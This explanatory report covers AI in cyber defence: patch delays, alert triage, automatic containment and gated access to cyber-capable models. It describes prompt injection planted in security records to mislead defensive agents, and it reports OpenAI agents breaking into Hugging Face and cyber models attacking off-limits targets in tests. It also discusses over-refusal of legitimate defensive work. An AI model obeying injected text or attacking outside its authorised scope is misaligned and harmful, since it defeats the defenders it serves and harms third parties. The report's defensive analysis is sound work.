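A released fix protects only the machines that have installed it, and this last step can take a long time. Debian's *CVE-2026-18924*, for example, describes a flaw in curl's library. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system that many servers use, had included the fix in its testing and development editions, but its two stable editions, which most organisations run, were still vulnerable. Anthropic's figure of 629 fixes does not show how many users have installed them.

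Faster discovery also adds work for the administrators who install patches. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Administrators who have to test updates before installing them may fall behind, even if every patch is easy to apply.

Delay matters because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose the maintainers of the date library add a check that rejects impossible months. Anyone who compares the two versions can infer that the old one handles such months badly. Software makers often hold back the details of a flaw for about 45 days after releasing a patch, to give users time to update, but in open-source software the change itself is public from the start. Working backwards from a patch used to take a skilled person some time, but the exploit_agent system that Google found did it automatically.

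Consider an organisation with 1,000 machines. Half of them get the fix on day 7 after its release and the other half on day 30. If a working exploit appears on day 10, the faster half is already safe, and 500 machines are exposed for 20 days each, which makes 10,000 machine-days. If the exploit appears on day 2, the faster half is exposed for 5 days and the slower half for 28:

500 × 5 + 500 × 28 = 16,500 machine-days.

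An exploit that arrives eight days earlier increases the organisation's exposure by 65%. The organisation can offset this by updating the slower machines sooner.

| Exploit appears | Slower half updated on day 30 | Slower half updated on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 10,000 machine-days | 2,000 machine-days |
| Day 2 | 16,500 machine-days | 8,500 machine-days |

If the organisation updates the slower half of its machines on day 14, the early exploit causes less exposure than the late one did under the old schedule. Updating the faster half on day 1 instead would help much less, because the slower half would still contribute 14,000 machine-days. Machine-days measure how long machines are exposed, not how many are broken into. An attacker who scans the whole internet on day 2 could reach every unpatched machine that afternoon, while an attacker who never looks at this organisation would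 do it no harm even if the machines stayed unpatched for a month.

A supposed exploit may also not work, as with most of the hundreds that followed October's PHP fixes. The number of published exploits is therefore a poor measure of danger, but defenders can't ignore them, since an attacker needs only one that works. Like the false reports sent to curl's maintainers, exploits that don't work take almost no effort to produce but take time to rule out.

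### Exploited zero-days in 2026

Quick updates do not help against zero-days, so finding the flaws first is the better defence. The figures for 2026 are discouraging. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025.

The totals do not show how attackers found each flaw. AI is an obvious possibility, since models now find many flaws of this kind. Google recognised from the code that AI had built the exploit it reported in May, but attackers who tidy up their code, or use AI only to find flaws, would leave no such traces.

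Chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If zero-days turned up independently at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 450 months. But they are not fully independent, because attackers often combine several flaws in one operation, so the discovery of a single campaign can add three or four to a month's total. August may also have been exceptional, and one month is not enough to show a lasting increase.

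Several other causes could raise the count:

- Investigators may be getting better at noticing attacks, perhaps with the help of AI. The count includes only the zero-days that someone has detected, so it can rise while the true number stays the same.
- Maintainers who review more old code may find flaws that attackers had been using unnoticed for years.
- More groups may be buying or developing exploits for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The monthly count had already risen from eight to 11 before August.
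- Attackers who expect AI to expose their secret flaws soon may decide to use them while they still work. In that case defenders' success would cause a temporary rise in attacks.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to report vulnerabilities to the authorities since 11 September 2026. The requirement began too late to explain the August figure, but it could reveal zero-days that companies would previously have kept to themselves, raising the counts for later months and making them harder to compare with earlier ones.

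## AI in detecting and responding to intrusions

Organisations also need to detect and remove intruders, because updates cannot stop an attacker who has a zero-day or a stolen password. Large organisations usually have a security operations team for this, and smaller ones may hire an outside company.

### What a security team does

Suppose someone signs in as a company's accountant at 3 a.m. from a country where the company has no staff. Responding can take five steps.

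| Step | In this example | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Collect records | Software copies the sign-in record to a central system | Little, since ordinary software does most of this |
| Sort alerts (triage) | A rule raises an alert, and someone decides whether it deserves attention | Judges whether the alert is real and puts the queue in order |
| Investigate | An analyst checks what the account did next | Searches the records and explains unfamiliar code |
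| Contain | The team ends the session and blocks the account | May choose or start an action, though a fixed rule can often do this too |
| Recover | The team restores altered files and replaces credentials | Little, since people do most of this |

AI products concentrate on sorting and investigating alerts, because people don't have time to do it all. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. Only a small fraction are genuine attacks, and tired analysts miss some of them. The paper's system divides the work on each alert among several agents. One examines the sequence of activity, others fetch evidence from outside systems, and another weighs the findings and reaches a decision that a person can check.

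### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company records 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so it raises

100 × 0.90 + 999,900 × 0.01 = 90 + 9,999 = 10,089 alerts.

Only 90 of these alerts are real, fewer than one in a hundred. Harmless events outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than real alerts. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

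Now suppose an AI system sorts the alerts, keeping 90% of the real ones and dismissing 95% of the false ones.

| | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Alerts from the detector | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Alerts left after AI triage | 81 | 500 | 14% |

At ten minutes per alert, analysts would need about 1,680 hours to check every alert the detector raised, but only about 97 hours to check those left after triage. Most of the remaining alerts are still false. Triage also cannot catch the ten malicious events that never raised an alert, and in this example it wrongly dismisses nine more.

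AI triage can still help a team catch more attacks by making a more sensitive detector practical. If the detector caught 98% of malicious events and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones, it would raise 30,095 alerts, far too many for people to check. The same triage system would reduce them to about 1,588, of which 88 would be real. The team would catch seven more malicious events but have to check about 1,000 more alerts. This assumes that the AI judges the extra alerts as accurately as the others, though they may be harder to judge.

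### Measured effects on speed and accuracy

Some of the strongest results come from vendors. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes Microsoft's trial of its own AI agent, which sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. Microsoft says analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real phishing emails per minute of work, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%.

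Random assignment makes this better evidence than a customer's testimonial, but part of the gain came from the agent reordering the queue. Analysts who see the emails most likely to be phishing first will find more per minute, but if they would have finished the queue anyway, the order does not change how many they find in total. And if the 77% is a relative rise in the share of correct verdicts, the analysts without the agent were right at most about 56% of the time, and a more accurate team would have less to gain.

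The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry non-profit, worked with Dropzone AI, which sells an AI analyst, to study more than 140 human analysts. It reported that analysts with AI assistance were faster and more accurate than those working manually. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the analysts investigated simulated alerts that had already passed the first sort. The study therefore provides little evidence of how AI performs on the first sort, where nearly all the alerts are false.

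Everyday use can be much more modest. *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, analysed a ten-month trial at the security company eSentire. The 45 analysts asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, or roughly seven a month each. Most were about routine, low-stakes tasks, such as interpreting technical data, editing text or working out what some malware does. The model is now long out of date, and the number of questions does not show whether the analysts caught more attacks.

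*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested how well four models could judge security alerts without analysts. One set had 50 real and 50 false alerts, and the other had 5 real and 30 false ones. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alerts and was also highly accurate on the real ones.

Live alerts contain a far smaller share of real attacks than the evenly split test set, which makes the task harder. On that set, the hypothetical triage system above would keep 45 real alerts and two or three false ones, so about 95% of the alerts it kept would be real. With the same error rates in the company example, only 14% would be real. The test sets are also small. A model that correctly dismissed all 80 false alerts could still have a true error rate of up to about 3.7% on such alerts, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would wrongly keep about 370 of the company's 9,999 false alerts.

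A later benchmark, presented in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), is closer to an analyst's job. It tests five kinds of agent, each of which starts from a single alert and must search a live record system for evidence before deciding whether to pass the alert on. The paper calls the use of AI agents for reliable first-stage triage "largely underexplored". It is even harder to test whether these products stop real intrusions sooner, because any one company has few serious intrusions to compare.

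### Why faster attacks favour automatic containment

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks over the previous two to three months. The NCSC attributes the increase largely to frameworks such as ARTEX, together with cheap open models and illegal resellers of AI access.

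Attacks using ARTEX, an autonomous penetration testing framework, are often easy to notice. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says this noisy activity may set off alerts, but the attack moves so fast that defenders have little time to coordinate a response. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) notes that the FBI did not say how common this was.

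The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide from a 90-day campaign that began on 30 November, cites security firms' figures on how quickly intruders act. One firm found that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. At that pace, an intruder will already be on a second system if a manager takes an hour to approve a response. Another firm found that data theft began within 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated.

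The 2025 figures predate ARTEX, which appeared in July 2026, so AI frameworks did not create the problem. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* cites Mandiant's finding that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and another taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The time fell because the first group began installing the second group's malware in advance, which requires no AI.

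#### The cost of a false alarm

Software can respond in seconds, but it can also lock out people who have done nothing wrong. If the company in the example blocked an account for every alert left after triage, about six of every seven blocks would be mistakes.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the action. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the extra loss from waiting for a person to approve the response, and *C* the cost of interrupting legitimate work. Acting at once is worthwhile on average if

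*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

With *p* at 14%, *L* must be more than about six times *C*. Ending an employee's session easily passes this test, because the employee only has to sign in again. Shutting down a hospital's records system may fail it, since the outage could do more harm than the delay. A company can therefore let software act on fairly weak evidence when the action does little harm and is easy to undo, and require much stronger evidence before it takes a service offline.

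The FBI similarly advises organisations to begin with one service and two protections they already have, such as a limit on repeated requests and the ability to end a user's session. After testing each protection, staff should repeat an everyday task, such as paying a bill, to check that the service still works. Each automatic action needs a time for review and a named person who can reverse it. The person responsible for an essential service should keep control of any action that could interrupt it and write down in advance when they would take it offline. Some industrial and safety equipment is safer running with limited access or functions than shut down.

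Containment can also fail by doing too little. Blocking new sign-ins to a stolen account may leave the attacker's open session running, so the FBI recommends using a practice account to test both blocking sign-ins and ending open sessions.

#### Rules or agents

The British government has a more ambitious plan, called Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) envisages AI agents that find weaknesses and defend against them, potentially without human intervention. The plan requires AI that is reliable and explainable enough to use on live systems at scale, and individual organisations would keep control of their agents (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*).

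In May, the UK and its partners issued joint guidance telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Disconnecting a company's servers is not a low-risk task, so letting an agent do it is hard to reconcile with that guidance. In August, the NCSC also urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

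Much automatic containment doesn't need an agent. A fixed rule can end a session when certain conditions hold, and people can test it in advance. An agent is more useful when the evidence is ambiguous, but its response is then harder to predict. Attackers have an advantage because they can tolerate an agent that breaks things. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political. Before a defender can disconnect a machine, somebody has to accept responsibility for whatever stops working.

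### A defensive agent that reads the attacker's text

Security records contain text written by outsiders. The record of a failed sign-in may include whatever username the visitor typed, and a reported email includes whatever its sender wrote. A defensive agent that reads this material is vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker could plant text that leads the agent to dismiss a real alert, or to block legitimate accounts and cause an outage.

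Attackers have already tried to manipulate defensive AI. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reports that TeamPCP, the group behind the supply-chain attacks in March, used prompt injection to influence AI security scanners as well as coding assistants.

Protecting records from tampering stops an intruder from deleting evidence, but it does not keep out the planted text, which is part of the genuine record from the start. A safer design gives the agent that reads the records no power to act. The agent returns one of a few fixed verdicts, and ordinary software decides what to do, using evidence that the attacker cannot easily write, such as the number of machines an account has contacted. A cap on how many accounts the software may block in an hour would limit the damage from a manipulated verdict. The agent could still dismiss a real attack, so people should check a sample of the alerts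 it rejects.

### Watching behaviour when malware keeps changing

Security products have long recognised malware by comparing files with known samples. Even a small change to a file can defeat that comparison, and AI can make such changes quickly. GTG-20006's agents, for example, rebuilt its malware until security products no longer detected it.

Even when its code keeps changing, the malware still has to do something useful for the attacker, such as reading stored credentials, switching off security software or sending data out. These actions are harder to disguise than the code. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) notes that the frameworks have not changed attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. It advises defenders to watch for large bursts of activity, disabled security tools and outgoing traffic unusual for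 a particular system.

Behaviour can also reveal an intruder who is using a legitimate account. In one of Mandiant's cases, an attacker took over a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant, stole access tokens and spread the Shai-Hulud worm across about 100 of the company's code repositories. Because the session belonged to a real employee, the sudden changes to so many repositories would have been a much better clue than the account name.

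Unusual behaviour does not prove an attack. A developer's coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an hour during ordinary work, so a rule that flags bursts of commands will also flag many developers. Security teams need to know what is normal for each account and machine, and this changes as more employees use agents. An attacker can slow down to blend in, but this gives defenders more time to respond.

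### Mandiant's guidance and who can follow it

*ARTEX and Friends*, published by Google Threat Intelligence Group on 30 October 2026, includes Mandiant's guidance to organisations on closing the gaps exploited in intrusions run by agent frameworks. In its September report, Mandiant had named stronger identity controls, faster response and real-time monitoring of behaviour as priorities for defending against autonomous attacks.

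CISA lists the October guidance among its recommended resources, and its own alert gives practical steps that fit the same priorities:

- For identity, it recommends login methods that resist phishing, and accounts with only the permissions they need.
- For speed, it recommends prompt updates and named staff who may carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested.
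- For monitoring, it recommends copying records to a separate, protected system that defenders actively watch.

CISA also advises organisations to remove systems from the public internet where they can, and to divide their networks so that one compromised machine does not expose the rest. Most of this advice is older than AI agents.

Small organisations may struggle to follow this guidance. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes someone at a small water utility who receives a warning at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Thomas wants the US government to fund round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share, and regional responders who understand industrial systems. AI triage could be especially valuable to a utility where nobody watches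 alerts overnight. But automatic containment is riskier there, because there may be nobody awake to notice if the software disconnects the wrong system.

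## Who may use the most cyber-capable models

Suppose a user reports that a malformed date crashes a date library. To confirm the report, the maintainer may ask a model to produce a date that triggers the crash. An attacker who wants to crash programs that use the library could send the same request and claim to be the maintainer, so the wording doesn't show who sent it.

The abilities that help defenders also help attackers, and this dual-use problem grows with the model's ability. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The exploits could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. OpenAI reported the flaws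 so that the maintainers could fix them, but a criminal with the same results would have had 588 possible zero-days.

According to Cycode, a code security company in Anthropic's access programme, Anthropic blocks requests with almost no defensive use, such as developing ransomware, for all users. Anthropic also blocks high-risk dual-use requests, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but lets vetted users unlock them.

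### The developers' controls

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. These refusals need no extra software, but the model has to base them on what it can see in the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

Classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and block or flag suspicious ones. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) admits that its system-level safeguards can also block legitimate defensive work. It includes a test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as ones to combine several exploits or bypass a login:

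| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without system-level safeguards | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Turning off the system-level safeguards made almost no difference, so nearly all the refusals in this test must come from the model's own training. OpenAI therefore trained separate models for users who need the kind of help this model refuses. The percentages reflect how often the models comply more than how skilled they are. On one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

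Account investigation can reveal attacks that a filter misses, because an attack may consist of many requests that each look harmless. Investigators can compare requests over weeks and across accounts and then ban the user, though the user may already have done some harm by then.

With identity checks, an AI developer focuses on who is making a request rather than on the request itself. It gives wider access to people who can prove who they are and what they work on, and keeps the stricter limits for everyone else.

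In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, and Shao reports that they can use it without its cyber guardrails. OpenAI says it delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse.

### Anthropic's programme

In April 2026, Anthropic initially gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the aim was to give defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users.

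Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5 to the public with dual-use cyber work blocked. In August it made Mythos 5 available inside Claude Security, whose customers receive scan results but cannot prompt the model directly. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to steer the model.

Vetted users can now have direct access too. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October, adds Mythos models and sets three tiers of access. The programme previously covered only Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access.

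| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
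| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A firm that wants Red Team Access also needs evidence of its work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must show at least a year in business, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

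Applicants must also protect their accounts, because anyone who stole one would gain its wider access. Defense Access requires a second login check and new API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will require a phishing-resistant login method and will no longer allow long-lived keys. The higher tiers already require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

Anthropic keeps data from members' sessions to monitor for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. By default, people review the automated safety flags. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and several other activities remain banned in every tier. Approval covers only an organisation's own security work, and serving customers requires a separate application. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model.

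### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI admitted more people from the start. In April it added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, giving users with stronger proof of identity access to more capable tools. Since August its Daybreak programme has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and gives access to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards. Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models, for exploit development and authorised attacks. Approved individuals can join either tier, whereas Anthropic admits individuals only to its lowest tier.

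OpenAI verifies members' identities, monitors their use and requires them to attest that their work is authorised. Since 1 September, individual accounts have needed a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login.

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, has stricter terms. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model went first to selected Daybreak Red customers, with the rest of that tier to follow over the coming weeks. By default, requests through OpenAI's programming interface must come from approved networks. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI also added account security requirements, more frequent checks on high-risk requests and more monitoring for rule-breaking by the model.

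That last measure responds to the risk that an honest user's agent attacks something it shouldn't, which identity checks do not address. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test that paired a hard assignment with easy targets that were off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of those targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations when the instructions were included.

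OpenAI says its specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, is better at most cyber tasks than GPT-6 Astra, which the public can use with safeguards, even when Astra doesn't refuse. But Irregular, which tested both, found them broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. If Irregular is right, approved customers mainly gain fewer refusals, and Astra's safeguards are the main thing keeping this level of capability from the public.

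Monitoring has also caused a dispute. In late October OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that their work would train models that competed with their businesses. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

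### Open-weight models and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Most of these controls depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. An open-weight model runs wherever someone installs it.

| Control | On a hosted service | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Part of the model | Still there, but the new owner can remove it |
| Classifiers | The developer applies them to requests | The new owner can leave them out |
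| Account investigation | The developer can examine requests | The developer sees no requests |
| Identity checks | The developer can refuse or withdraw access | Anyone can pass on a copy |
| Staged release | The developer can pause or reverse it | The developer cannot recall the copies |
| Removing material from training | The model learns less about attacks | The gap remains unless someone trains the model further |

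Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks.

Moonshot tried the last control in the table on its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. The company removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, while keeping general coding skills. It said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

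On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model solved 81% of tasks, a similar version without the safety measures solved 90.5%, and the earlier K3 solved 33.3%. Filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Skill at exploiting software evidently comes largely from material that the filter missed or that a developer cannot remove without making the model worse at programming.

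Moonshot did keep to its stated aim in one respect, since the released Kimi scored below the open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's model scored 85.7% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). An attacker can use DeepSeek's model instead, so filtering by one developer does little unless others do it too. The scores also don't show how much of the lost skill someone could restore with further training.

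### What is known about effectiveness

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in its September 2026 misuse report. This is the most direct evidence from real attackers, and it is what one would expect if the stricter safeguards and limited access worked.

There are other possible explanations. The cases begin in December 2025, but Mythos Preview reached its first outside users only in April 2026. Attackers were also succeeding with weaker models, so they had less reason to put effort into misusing the stronger ones. Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and someone who got past its safeguards might also have evaded its investigators. It does report one case of misuse of a Fable or Mythos-class model outside cybersecurity, in which someone used the model's output to train another model.

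In the same cases, the safeguards on the other Claude models did not prevent serious intrusions. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers continuously try to get around its protections. Attackers can also use stolen accounts to get past an identity check, although the criminal group that looked for an unreleased Claude model failed in every attempt.

GPT-6 Astra's safeguards also let some forbidden cyber requests through in OpenAI's own tests.

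There is less evidence about vetting. Neither Anthropic, in its description of its programme, nor OpenAI, in its August announcement, says how many approved users it has removed for misuse. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because a low one could result from careful selection or weak monitoring.

### The arguments over restriction

#### Time for fixes

Supporters of restriction mainly argue that it gives defenders a head start. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, agrees and calls limited access a practical response, because misuse could otherwise outpace the maintainers' reviews. GPT-6 Cyber's Linux results support this argument, because it was better for those flaws to be found by someone who would report them.

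Restricting access gives defenders a head start, which is useful only if they fix flaws before it ends. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and the backlog of flaws Anthropic has found in open-source software suggests that many fixes would come too late. Maintainers can fix the most urgent flaws faster, so restriction probably helps most when defenders focus on those.

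#### Large firms and small projects

O'Shei objects that vetted access protects companies that can afford it, while the open-source projects those companies depend on have no comparable budget. Independent maintainers then receive large numbers of findings from other people's tools.

Open-source maintainers and independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access with an ordinary paid subscription, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers $1 billion in credits to defenders. But individual members of Anthropic's programme cannot get the tier that allows exploit development, however skilled they are, and a new two-person testing firm may not be able to produce the required evidence.

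#### Legitimate work that gets blocked

Many defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Refusals harm defenders most during an attack. If a hospital discovers an intruder and the model refuses to analyse the malware, two days is a long time to wait for approval. The intruder may already be using a stolen account or an open model.

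Developers reply that ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code and sorting alerts, needs no special access, and that vetting removes many of the blocks on other defensive work. Vetting works for organisations that apply before they need help, but smaller ones often don't, so they may have to rely on a security company already approved to work for clients. Anthropic also warns that its models will still refuse some approved users' requests by mistake.

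#### Open models catching up

Restricting a hosted model mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules if attackers can download an equally capable one. In July, about three months after Mythos Preview went to its first partners, Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts.

Although K3 completed one network, it still trailed the strongest American models, reaching step 17 of 32 on average against their 28.5. On a separate test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks. The gap has probably narrowed since, given K3.1 Pro's scores on Moonshot's test, but closed models have improved too.

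Open models also help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital could run one without applying for access or sending confidential code to an outside company.

The case for restricting a model is therefore strongest when it has a new capability that open models lack, and it weakens as open models catch up. A developer that restricts a model should widen access as the gap closes, roughly as Anthropic and OpenAI did during 2026. Bans and monitoring can still be useful after that, because some attackers will keep using hosted models for their quality or convenience.

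### Government positions and rules

The US government has influenced access mainly by working with the companies. OpenAI says it first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told officials who was taking part. Anthropic works with the government to review every application for Specialized Access. The companies still run these programmes and can change their terms.

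Britain's AISI and America's CAISI test models and publish some of the results. Their assessment of Kimi K3 came out four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, which gave defenders a little warning.

China proposed binding rules in October 2026. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. Baptista reported on 24 October that the draft was still open for public comment. People in any country can download open-weight models, so the effect of the rules on companies such as Moonshot would depend on whether they covered published weights.

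The EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty, which took effect in September, does not regulate who may use a model to look for vulnerabilities.
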